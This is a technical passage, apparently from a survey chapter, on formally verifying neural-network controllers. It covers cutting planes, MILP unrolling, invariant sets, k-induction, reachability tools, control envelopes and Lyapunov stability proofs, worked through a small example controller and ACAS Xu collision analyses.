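β-CROWN was faster than BaBSR because it could afford about 200 times as many branches. Cuts then made most of those branches unnecessary. Gurobi did surprisingly well for a general-purpose solver, and its good neuron bounds probably deserve much of the credit: an older MILP-based verifier in the same comparison timed out on 68 per cent of the queries.

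For large networks, CPLEX may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore take cuts from the search itself. When the verifier has settled a part, no counterexample can have that combination of neuron states. If $P$ is the set of neurons that the part fixes as on and $N$ the set that it fixes as off, the cut is

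$$\sum_{i \in P} d_i - \sum_{i \in N} d_i \;\le\; |P| - 1.$$

In the worked example, ruling out "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off" gives the inequality $d_1 - d_2 \le 0$, which expresses the learned clause "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on". The inequality can do more than the clause because it also restricts fractional values, which may tighten the limit in parts of the search where neither neuron has been split.

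However, a cut in this raw form is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other part already differs from the settled one in at least one neuron. The method, BICCOS, strengthens the cuts by dropping the neuron states that contributed least and checking that the proof still works. In the example, neuron 2 alone is enough, so the cut becomes $d_2 \ge 1$. BICCOS also grows several small search trees with different branching orders before the main search, since a cut from one tree can help in another. It explores parts near the root first because they fix few neurons and so produce short cuts.

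On two sets of queries about image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, β-CROWN proved 119 and 135 properties. With cuts from CPLEX added, it proved 119 and 134, while BICCOS proved 125 and 140. On a set with smaller networks, CPLEX's cuts raised the number of properties proved from 20 to 25, and BICCOS proved 26. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow both kinds of cut and decide whether to run the MILP solver based on the size of the problem.

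### Small controllers, MILP solvers and completeness

Most controllers are far smaller than these classifiers, and for small networks α,β-CROWN still relies on a MILP solver. According to the team's description in Ladner and colleagues' report, the 2026 version can pass such a network to the solver as a complete mixed-integer program, using neuron bounds from α-CROWN. Some of the competition's benchmarks required a Gurobi licence. An earlier version also used MILPs to tighten the neuron bounds of small fully connected networks, and spent up to 80 per cent of its time budget on this before branching.

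When the input has few dimensions, as in ACAS Xu, splitting the input region works better than splitting neurons. The verifier may halve the longest side of the box, or the side along which the current linear bound changes most. For the worked controller, one cut at $x = 0$ is enough. On $[-2, 0]$ neuron 2 is off and the command is at most 1, and on $[0, 2]$ neuron 1 is on and the command is at most 0. The verifier recomputes the neuron bounds automatically here, because each half is a new, smaller box.

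*Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming on a CPU to find the best possible final bound for safety properties of physical systems. These bounds take longer to compute but are tighter, so they greatly reduce the number of subproblems. On some of the hardest queries, this approach is faster than GPU-based branch and bound.

The verifier remains complete when the linear program is replaced, provided that it splits ReLU neurons and finds the best multipliers. A network has finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has split all the unstable ones, the network is affine in every part and the bound is exact. Valid cuts preserve completeness because they never remove a true behaviour. Splitting the input can continue indefinitely, since a box can always be halved again. If the largest command is strictly below the limit, the boxes eventually become small enough for the bounds to prove it, but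 if it equals the limit exactly, the bounds may keep approaching the limit without settling the query.

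## Proving safety when the controller drives a physical system

On its own, the two-neuron controller looks faultless. Its command never exceeds 1, so it cannot trip the amplifier, and it never pushes the state away from zero. A solver proves both properties at once. Now connect the controller to its plant, $x' = 1.2x + u$, and suppose that the machine hits a mechanical stop when $|x|$ reaches 10. Each piece of the controller gives one piece of the closed loop:

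$$
x' = \begin{cases} 1.2x + 1 & \text{if } x \le -1,\\ 0.2x & \text{if } -1 \le x \le 1,\\ 1.2x - 1 & \text{if } x \ge 1. \end{cases}
$$

From $x = 4$, the next states are 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27, and the state keeps falling towards zero. From $x = 6$, they are 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73, and the state passes 10 at the ninth step. The controller still pushes in the right direction, but its strongest push is 1, and at $x = 6$ the plant adds $0.2x = 1.2$ in one step. The two balance at $x = 5$. We cannot find this limit from the network's weights alone, because it depends on the plant's factor of 1.2.

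### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The properties that Katz and colleagues proved for the ACAS Xu networks have the same gap. Property 3 guarantees a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't undo it. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whether the networks prevent collisions. The analysis favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

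They also changed the system slightly so that they could analyse it. Before each run of a network, the changed system rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same grid point get the same advisory, so running the network once per grid point replaces any reasoning about its neurons. The search then works backwards from the collisions:

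1. Divide the collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, into 1,267,200 parts according to position, heading, speeds, last advisory and whether the altitude gap was closing.
2. For each part, compute the states one second earlier from which the last advisory leads into it. The turn rate is constant during that second, which makes the motion linear and the computed set exact.
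3. Run the networks at the grid points in this set and keep only the states in which they really issue that advisory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no states remain for any part, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets back to a starting state, it has found a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay that collision with the original networks. If the replay ends safely, they make the grid finer and search again.

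The first collisions appeared within a minute, and they also happened with the original networks. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In another, which is more worrying, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

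Random simulation missed a type of collision that the backward search found. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude gap was closing. Nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the controlled aircraft never collided when flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second.

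The method also proved the rounded system safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof does not apply to the original networks, which do not round their inputs, and it checks for collisions only once per second. The search found another collision using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range.

### Unrolling the loop

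For a ReLU controller and a linear plant, a MILP solver can treat several steps of the closed loop exactly. As in Sosnin and Tsay's four-step problems, the program contains one copy of the controller per step, and the plant's equation links the copies:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + 1 - a_{1,t} + a_{2,t}, \qquad t = 0, \dots, k-1.$$

This is called unrolling. To check whether the example system can hit the upper stop from $[-6, 6]$, the solver looks for an $x_0$ in that interval with $x_k \ge 10$. The query is unsatisfiable for every $k$ up to 8 and satisfiable at $k = 9$, with $x_0 = 6$ as a counterexample. Increasing $k$ until a violation appears is called bounded model checking.

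The binary variables make the problem hard to solve. Over $k$ steps, a controller with $n$ unstable neurons needs $kn$ of them, so nine steps of the two-neuron controller need 18 and ten steps of a network with 300 unstable neurons need 3,000. Later copies of the network are also harder than earlier ones, because their neuron bounds depend on all the steps before them. Suppose a verifier bounds the command between $-1$ and 1 but doesn't track how it depends on the state. Starting from $[-4, 4]$, it bounds the magnitude of the next three states by 5.8, 7.96 and 10.55, and reports a possible crash at the third step even though the system never crashes. The same effect made interval bounds nearly useless in Sosnin and Tsay's problems.

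A proof of safety for eight steps also doesn't guarantee safety at the ninth, as the worked system shows. A cruise controller has to be safe for the whole journey, however long it is.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the system starts in such a set and the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for ever. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, state the two conditions for a set $S$ and a closed loop $f$:

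- every state in $S$ satisfies the safety constraint;
- for every $x$ in $S$, the next state $f(x)$ is also in $S$.

Each condition involves at most one step, so the encoding needs only one copy of the controller. If the state is in $S$ now, it is in $S$ at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

For the worked system, let $S = [-c, c]$. The next state increases with $x$, so only the ends of the interval need checking. If $c < 1$, then $x' = 0.2x$ throughout the interval, so it shrinks. If $c \ge 1$, the upper end moves to $1.2c - 1$, which is at most $c$ exactly when $c \le 5$, and the lower end behaves the same way. The interval is therefore invariant exactly when $c \le 5$. For $c = 6$, the solver returns the counterexample $x = 6$, which moves to 6.2. We can therefore prove that the system never hits the stop from $[-4, 4]$ with a program that has two binary variables,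 whereas unrolling needed 18 to cover nine steps.

A violation means $x' > c$, but MILP solvers support only non-strict inequalities, so the query has to be $x' \ge c$. At $c = 5$, the solver returns $x = 5$, which is a false alarm because the next state is also 5 and doesn't exceed the limit. Yang and colleagues accept such rare false alarms because shrinking the set slightly removes them. With $c = 4.9$, the largest next state is 4.88 and the proof succeeds.

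An interval is easy to write down, but an invariant set in four dimensions may have a complicated shape. The usual way to describe it is through a function $B$ that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. The two conditions become

$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is safe}, \qquad\qquad B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x)) \le 0.$$

Such a $B$ is a barrier function because no trajectory can cross from negative to positive values of $B$. Many definitions add further conditions, such as a limit on how fast $B$ may rise even deep inside the set. For the worked system, $B(x) = |x| - 4.9$ works. If $B$ is itself a ReLU network, an exact solver can again decide whether it meets the conditions.

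The difficulty is finding the set. The system may still be safe when a candidate set fails. For example, $[-6, 6]$ is not invariant, but every trajectory from $[-4, 4]$ is safe. A safe set with a convenient shape may also not be invariant, even when a slightly different set is.

### k-induction

A weaker induction step sometimes makes up for not knowing a good invariant set. Ordinary induction asks whether one good state can lead to a bad one. $k$-induction asks whether $k$ good states in a row can. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives both parts of the proof as queries to a network verifier. Simplified, with $Q$ for the property and $I$ for the starting states, they are:

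$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Base:}\quad & I(x_0) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(x_0) \land \dots \land Q(x_{k-1}), \\
\text{Step:}\quad & Q(x_0) \land \dots \land Q(x_{k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(x_k),
\end{aligned}
$$

where each state follows from the one before through the closed loop. The base is bounded model checking over the first $k$ states. In the step, $x_0$ can be any state at all, so the argument applies at every later time.

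Suppose the machine in the worked example resonates when $x$ is between 3.6 and 3.7, and the property is that a system that starts in $[-1, 1]$ never enters that range. Suppose also that the invariance proof has shown that the state cannot leave $[-4, 4]$. Ordinary induction fails because 3.9 is outside the resonant range but moves to 3.68, which is inside it. With $k = 2$, a counterexample must also include a good state before 3.9. The only state that moves to 3.9 is $4.9/1.2 \approx 4.08$, which is outside $[-4, 4]$. Every other route into the resonant range also requires a state outside $[-4, 4]$, so the inductive step holds. The base case holds because the first two states lie in $[-1, 1]$.

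An engineer who thought of the invariant set $[-1, 1]$ would not have needed $k$-induction. The method is useful when nobody has thought of such a set, but the induction step contains up to $k$ copies of the controller, and there may be no $k$ that works. For instance, if the permitted range in the example were $[-5, 5]$, a state just below 5 could take any number of steps to drift down to 3.65, passing only through good states.

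In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) combined $k$-induction with a semi-automatic search for invariants in a tool called whiRL 2.0. They applied it to networks that control traffic in communication systems and proved safety and liveness properties that could not previously be proved. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens.

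### Exact backward reachable sets

Bak and Tran's backward search needed rounding because the states that lead to a given command form a complicated set. With a ReLU controller and a linear plant, that set is a union of polytopes, and one algebraic object can represent it exactly. A zonotope is the set of points $c + G\xi$ for which every entry of $\xi$ lies between $-1$ and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds entries that may only be $-1$ or 1, and linear equations that link the entries:

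$$\{\, c + G_c\,\xi_c + G_b\,\xi_b \;:\; A_c\,\xi_c + A_b\,\xi_b = b,\;\; \xi_c \in [-1,1]^{n_c},\;\; \xi_b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b} \,\}.$$

The graph of a ReLU consists of two line segments, so one binary variable can select the segment. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) used this to compute exact forward reachable sets, the states that the loop can reach from a given starting set, but the size of the representation grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) reduced the growth to linear and worked backward from an unsafe set, computing the states from which the loop enters it after exactly one step, two steps and so on. The system is safe for $T$ steps if and only if the starting set intersects none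 of these $T$ sets. Checking this takes one MILP per set.

In the worked example, let the unsafe set be $[10, 12]$. Going back one step replaces each end $x$ by $(x+1)/1.2$:

| Steps before the unsafe set | Exact backward reachable set |
|---|---|
| 1 | [9.17, 10.83] |
| 2 | [8.47, 9.86] |
| 5 | [7.01, 7.81] |
| 9 | [5.97, 6.36] |

The ninth set contains 6, which agrees with the unrolled query. The sets approach 5 from above but never reach it, so they never intersect $[-4, 4]$. Showing this requires the formula, because a solver that computes the sets one by one proves safety only for the steps it has computed.

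The number of binary variables grows with the number of steps, as it does in unrolling. One of the two test systems was a double integrator, which models a mass that a force pushes along a line. Its controller had 15 hidden neurons, and two more ReLUs clipped the command to $[-1, 1]$, so five steps required 85 binary variables. Computing all five sets took 0.05 seconds, and solving the MILPs took 0.64 seconds. Two earlier algorithms that over-approximate the backward sets took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds, and both raised a false alarm. For a robot with four state variables, the exact method took about as long. Both examples stop at five steps, so they are better evidence of the method's precision than of its ability to handle long horizons. Unlike with plain unrolling, an engineer can compute the backward sets once and then test many starting regions against them.

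### Enclosing a nonlinear plant

Few physical systems are linear. A pendulum's equations contain a sine and air drag depends on the square of speed, and neither can be written exactly in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). *OVERT* (2021) encloses each nonlinear function between two piecewise-linear ones. The closed loop then consists only of linear pieces, so a MILP solver can unroll it as before.

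On a piece from $p$ to $q$, the curve $x^2$ lies below the chord $(p+q)x - pq$ and above the tangent at the midpoint. Both lines stay within $(q-p)^2/4$ of the curve, so the error is at most 0.25 on a piece of width 1 and a quarter of that on a piece half as wide. Requiring $y$ to lie above several tangents takes no binary variables, because all of those constraints hold together, but requiring it to lie below a chain of chords does, because the solver has to select the chord that applies. Greater precision therefore requires more binaries at every time step, in addition to those for the network.

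Like the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, the enclosure gives valid proofs but can raise false alarms, so the user has to check any violation by simulating it with the true equations. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) extends backward sets to nonlinear plants, but the sets also become over-approximations. The paper's refinement procedure can reduce the excess but is not guaranteed to remove it.

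### Reachability tools

Another family of tools computes, for each moment, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in, without using an exact solver. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe over the period covered. These tools can work directly with differential equations, so they cover the time between control steps, which a discrete-time model skips.

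Verisig, an early example, converts a network with sigmoid activations into an equivalent hybrid system, which combines differential equations with discrete jumps. Flow\*, an existing program for such systems, then computes the reachable sets. It represents each set by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial preserves much of the information about how the command depends on the state, which a plain box would lose.

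Some information is still lost at every step, and the sets may grow until they touch the unsafe region even though no trajectory does. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, regard this as the main weakness of the approach and propose instead to solve the partial differential equation that defines the best possible reachable set. For a neural controller, a network verifier first bounds the command in each state, and the calculation assumes the worst command within those bounds. The result is sound but may still be too pessimistic if the bounds are loose. The standard method for solving the equation is also limited because it uses a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Yang and colleagues point out.

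*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of an annual comparison of set-based tools, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark systems. The table gives the seconds each tool took to prove six of the problems. A dash means the tool reported no result.

| System | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
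| Car following another | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Same robot, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 | – | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | – | – | not proved |

The number of state variables predicts little about how hard a system is to verify. CORA, which uses sets with polynomial boundaries, proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe in half a minute but failed on the four-variable docking problem. The docking controller must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target, and no tool has so far proved that it meets this nonlinear condition. Frequent control updates also make verification harder. A cart that balances a pole updates its command every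 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds its specification covers, and each update adds some error. CORA succeeded on this problem only after reducing every side of the box of starting states to 40 per cent of its length.

When the sets grow too large, verification tools usually split the starting region and analyze each part separately. CROWN-Reach, which combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, split the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 parts. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, it needed 640 parts with the standard controller and 25 with the one trained for robustness, so how a controller is trained can matter more than the choice of tool.

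The results also depend on how a tool models the control loop. Real controllers measure the state, compute a command and hold it until the next measurement. Immrax instead assumes that the command changes continuously with the state, and under this assumption the controller of a single pendulum violates its specification. The other three tools modeled a held command, as the benchmark describes, and proved the controller correct. Both results are correct for the systems modeled.

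The set of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The notable progress was in speed, as JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Every proof in the comparison covers a fixed period, and the longest period in any benchmark is 40 seconds.

### Unlimited time through a control envelope

Control engineers have proved many physical systems safe for unlimited time, but usually with simple rules as the controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses those proofs for neural networks. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the acceptable commands in each state without choosing among them. For a car following another, full braking is always acceptable, and other accelerations are acceptable if enough distance remains.

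For the worked plant and the safe set $[-5, 5]$, the envelope is

$$-5 \;\le\; 1.2x + u \;\le\; 5.$$

At $x = 4$ any command up to 0.2 is acceptable, and at $x = 5$ the command must be $-1$ or lower. A controller that always obeys the envelope keeps the state in $[-5, 5]$. The two-neuron controller obeys it, and its command at $x = 5$ is exactly $-1$. In this small case, checking the envelope is the same as checking invariance. The envelope is more useful when the plant follows differential equations, because those equations are handled once, in the proof about the envelope, and the network can be verified without them.

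That proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that may contain differential equations. The statement to prove has the form

$$\text{start} \;\to\; [\,(\text{controller};\ \text{plant})^*\,]\ \text{safe}.$$

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. The interactive theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. VerSAILLE obtains from this proof an invariant set and a formula that defines which commands the envelope permits in which states. The remaining query involves only the network and checks whether its command violates the formula in any state in the invariant set. If the query is unsatisfiable, the network can replace the envelope in the statement above, and the guarantee for unlimited time still holds.

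These formulas are rarely linear. For example, the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so a second method, Mosaic, first encloses the polynomials between piecewise-linear bounds, using the software package from *OVERT*. It then divides the input space into regions where the query has a simple form and passes each to a verifier for linear conditions. For the collision-avoidance networks below, a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

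The last stage removes the false alarms that the enclosure introduces. When the linear verifier finds a counterexample, it also identifies the surrounding region in which the neurons' on/off pattern stays the same. In that region, the network's output is an explicit affine function of its inputs. An SMT solver can then check the original polynomial condition with only the inputs as variables, however many neurons the network has. This makes Mosaic complete for polynomial conditions on piecewise-linear networks.

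Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each of its networks has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one is in use. The envelope and its invariant came from earlier work on the same family of systems. For intruders in level flight, the analysis covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and times to conflict of 6 to 40 seconds:

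| Previous advisory | Verdict | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
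| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb, then to descend, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. The analysis considers only states from which the envelope still offers a safe command, so these near collisions are avoidable. The hours in the table are the time taken to list every unsafe region, which helps with retraining or building a fallback controller. Finding the first counterexample took between two and a half minutes and an hour and a half.

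The two "safe" verdicts do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and when the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too. The proof for "do not climb" also depended on Mosaic's last stage, because the linear enclosure alone produced false counterexamples. A different case study, on steering an airship in gusty wind, showed that testing can miss a fault. The controller performed very well on average because only unlikely gusts exposed the fault, but it was unsafe in large parts of its input space.

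VerSAILLE needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. Researchers have published such envelopes for well-studied problems such as car following and collision avoidance, but constructing one for a new machine may take most of the verification effort.

### Learning the safe set

The alternative is to train a second network to describe the invariant set. Yang and colleagues do this for a fixed controller. Let $h(x) \le 0$ be the safety constraint. Their function $V(x)$ is the largest value that $h$ ever takes on the trajectory from $x$, so $V(x) \le 0$ means that the system stays safe for ever. It satisfies

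$$V(x) = \max\{\,h(x),\; V(f(x))\,\},$$

and a network can learn it by reducing the difference between the two sides at randomly chosen states. (In practice, a discount factor makes the training converge.) The trained network is only approximately right, so its set $\{x : V(x) \le 0\}$ may contain states that lead to a crash. But the set doesn't have to be the largest possible one. It only has to meet the two conditions for an invariant set, with the network in the role of the barrier function.

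A MILP solver can check both. For invariance, it searches for a state with $V(x) \le 0$ and $V(f(x)) \ge 0$. The program encodes the controller, the plant and two copies of $V$, all of which must be piecewise linear. The plant model may be a ReLU network trained to predict the next state, but then the proof applies to that model and not necessarily to the physical system.

The first version of $V$ usually has very many counterexamples, and the solver returns only one per run. A gradient search, which takes less computation, therefore runs first. It finds counterexamples in batches, and further training removes them. Ordinary gradient search gets stuck at the edge of the set when its next step would leave the set, so Yang and colleagues redirect the search along the edge. When this search finds no more counterexamples, the MILP solver runs. If the solver finds one, training resumes.

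Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, and even the empty set meets both conditions. The method therefore looks for safe states just outside the set that enter it within one step, and trains $V$ to include them. Adding such a state never breaks invariance. In the worked system, if the set is $[-4, 4]$, the state 4.1 moves to 3.92, so it can be added. Adding all such states enlarges the interval to $[-4.17, 4.17]$, and with repetition the interval approaches $[-5, 5]$.

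The other obstacle was verification time, which could exceed two hours for a fairly small $V$ and a plant with four state variables. The number of linear pieces in a network largely determines how many branches the solver explores, so the first training stage penalises neurons that switch on or off between neighbouring states. This produces a network with fewer pieces and nearly the same accuracy.

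With these measures, the method produced verified sets for all nine control tasks in the Cersyve-9 benchmark, whose plants have two to six state variables. It may still fail on other tasks because training never eliminates the last counterexamples, the solver runs out of time, or the set becomes empty.

A verified invariant set can also help keep a system safe under an unverified controller. At each step, a filter predicts the next state under the unverified controller's command. If that state lies in the set, the filter applies the command. Otherwise, it applies the verified controller's command, which is guaranteed to keep the state in the set because the set is invariant under that controller.

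## Proving stability, and retraining on counterexamples

An invariant set keeps the system safe, but the state may never settle inside it. A satellite that has to point at a ground station must also reach the right attitude and stay there. The target is an equilibrium $x^*$, a state that the closed loop maps to itself. A stability proof shows that the state converges to $x^*$ from every starting point in some region. In the worked system, $x^* = 0$.

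### The Lyapunov conditions

Instead of following trajectories for ever, a stability proof tracks a single number. A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns this number to each state, much as a pendulum with friction has an energy that runs down as it comes to rest. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, state the conditions for a discrete-time closed loop $f$:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \;\text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

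Here $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the conditions must hold throughout a bounded sublevel set $\{x : V(x) \le \rho\}$. The state cannot leave this set, because $V$ never rises. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its initial value, so $V$ tends to zero and the state tends to $x^*$. The set therefore lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

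For the worked system, $V(x) = |x|$ is enough. Each step changes $V$ by $-0.8x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and by $0.2x - 1$, which is also negative, when $x$ is between 1 and 5. Negative states behave symmetrically, so $V$ falls for every nonzero $x$ between $-5$ and $5$. At $x = 5$ the state does not change, and beyond 5 it grows, so the region of attraction is exactly the interval between $-5$ and $5$, excluding the endpoints. On $[-4, 4]$, the smallest relative drop is at $x = \pm 4$, where $V$ falls from 4 to 3.8, or 5 per cent, so the conditions hold with $\kappa = 0.05$.

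To prove that $V$ decreases everywhere, a single query searches for a counterexample, a nonzero $x$ in $[-4, 4]$ with $V(f(x)) \ge V(x)$. The encoding contains one copy of the controller, the plant's equation and two copies of $V$. A MILP solver can maximise $V(f(x)) - V(x)$, which here is $|x'| - |x|$. Of the two absolute values, only $|x'|$ needs a binary variable, because the solver is maximising it. The two neurons need one each, so three binary variables are enough for a guarantee that covers unlimited time.

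A solver usually checks that $V$ decreases throughout a box, but a state that starts in the box may still leave it. For example, if $V = |x|$ decreases at each step from any nonzero state in $[-4.9, 3]$, a state at $-4$ could still jump to $3.5$, which is outside the box, because $V$ falls from $4$ to $3.5$. The stability proof therefore covers only the sublevel sets of $V$ that fit in the box, which here are those inside $[-3, 3]$. Dai and colleagues find the largest such set by minimising $V$ over the boundary of the box, which is another MILP with one extra binary variable per face.

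### The gap at the origin

At $x = 0$ both $V(f(x))$ and $V(x)$ are zero, so a query with $\ge$ always returns the equilibrium as a counterexample. Excluding that single point does not help much, because numerical solvers work to a tolerance. At $x = 10^{-7}$, $V$ falls by $8 \times 10^{-8}$, which a solver with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ cannot distinguish from zero. Verifiers therefore often exclude a small ball around the equilibrium.

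Excluding the ball $|x| < 0.1$ from the worked query leaves an interval on each side. On $[0.1, 4]$, $V$ decreases by at least $0.08$ per step, with the smallest decrease at $x = 0.1$. Every trajectory from $[-4, 4]$ must therefore enter the ball within 49 steps, and the one from $x = 4$ takes ten. But the query does not rule out that the state keeps moving inside the ball without converging, so the proof needs a second part.

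In the example, the second part is easy because the controller is linear between $-1$ and $1$. The closed loop there is $x' = 0.2x$, so the state shrinks to zero. In several dimensions, a linear system $x' = Ax$ converges from every state exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude below 1. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) handle both parts for smooth nonlinear systems in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*. They use an interval-based SMT solver to check the conditions outside the ball. Inside it, they linearise the system and use semidefinite programming, described below, to find a local certificate. The proof is complete only if this certificate covers the entire ball.

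Dai and colleagues maximise the violation of each condition over the whole box, without excluding any region. They look for a maximum of exactly zero, which is the value at $x^*$. In practice they accept values around $10^{-6}$, so they could miss a tiny violation close to the target.

### A linear controller near the target

Karg and Lucia prove stability without a Lyapunov function for the whole region. The neurons' on/off pattern at the equilibrium defines a polytope around it in which the controller is affine, $u = Kx + b$. If $b = 0$ and the closed-loop eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, linear theory gives an invariant set around the equilibrium from which the state converges to it. They then use MILPs to prove that every starting state is in this set after $k$ steps.

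A trained network rarely has $b = 0$ exactly, so the controlled system settles slightly away from the target. Karg and Lucia correct this without retraining by changing only the last layer. This leaves the boundaries between the network's pieces in place, because they depend only on the hidden layers. They solve a convex optimisation problem to find the smallest change that turns the piece around the equilibrium into a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller when no limit is active. This is possible if enough neurons with independent weights are on at the equilibrium.

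Karg and Lucia's test system has two state variables and a command limited to $[-1, 1]$. Its matrix describes an undamped oscillator, although they call it a double integrator. The controller has one layer of ten neurons, followed by two ReLUs that clip the command. The squared changes to the last layer add up to only 0.0005. They used one-step programs to prove that the starting region is invariant, and six-step programs to prove that every trajectory from it reaches the linear region's invariant set. That set has seven sides, so the second proof takes seven programs, each with up to 72 binary variables. They report no solving times.

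For the worked controller, the same method needs eight steps because the state 4 takes that long to enter $[-1, 1]$. The program has 16 binary variables, compared with three in the Lyapunov query, but the engineer does not have to find a $V$.

### Comparison with a baseline controller

If the network imitates a controller already proved stable, it may be enough to show that the two never differ by much. Suppose a network imitates the two-neuron controller with an error of at most 0.1. For $x$ above 1, the next state is then at most $1.2x - 0.9$, which is less than $x$ only for $x$ below 4.5. Near zero, $|x'|$ is at most $0.2|x| + 0.1$, so the state is only certain to approach $[-0.125, 0.125]$. The error shrinks the provable region of attraction and leaves a small set in which the state may not settle. Switching to the linear law $u = -x$ inside that set restores convergence to zero.

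*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) applies this argument to MPC. The baseline is tube MPC, which tightens its limits so that it tolerates any disturbance of the command up to a chosen size. A MILP computes the largest difference between the network's command and the baseline's. If that difference is no larger than the chosen size, the network stays within the limits and drives the state towards a small invariant set, where a linear controller takes over. Alsmeier and colleagues' conditions on the training data serve the same purpose, but Schwan, Jones and Kuhn compute the bound from the trained network.

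The case study is a DC-DC power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one command. The tube MPC tolerates a disturbance of 0.1. A network with two layers of 50 neurons, trained on the tube MPC's solutions at 5,000 states, differs from the MPC by at most 0.073. This is within the tolerated disturbance, which proves stability wherever the tube MPC has a solution.

Ordinary MPC offers no such tolerance, so Schwan and colleagues check a Lyapunov condition directly. Let $J^*(x)$ be the cost of the best MPC plan from state $x$. This cost serves as the Lyapunov function, and the condition is

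$$J^*\bigl(Ax + B\,u(x)\bigr) - J^*(x) \;\le\; -\epsilon \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

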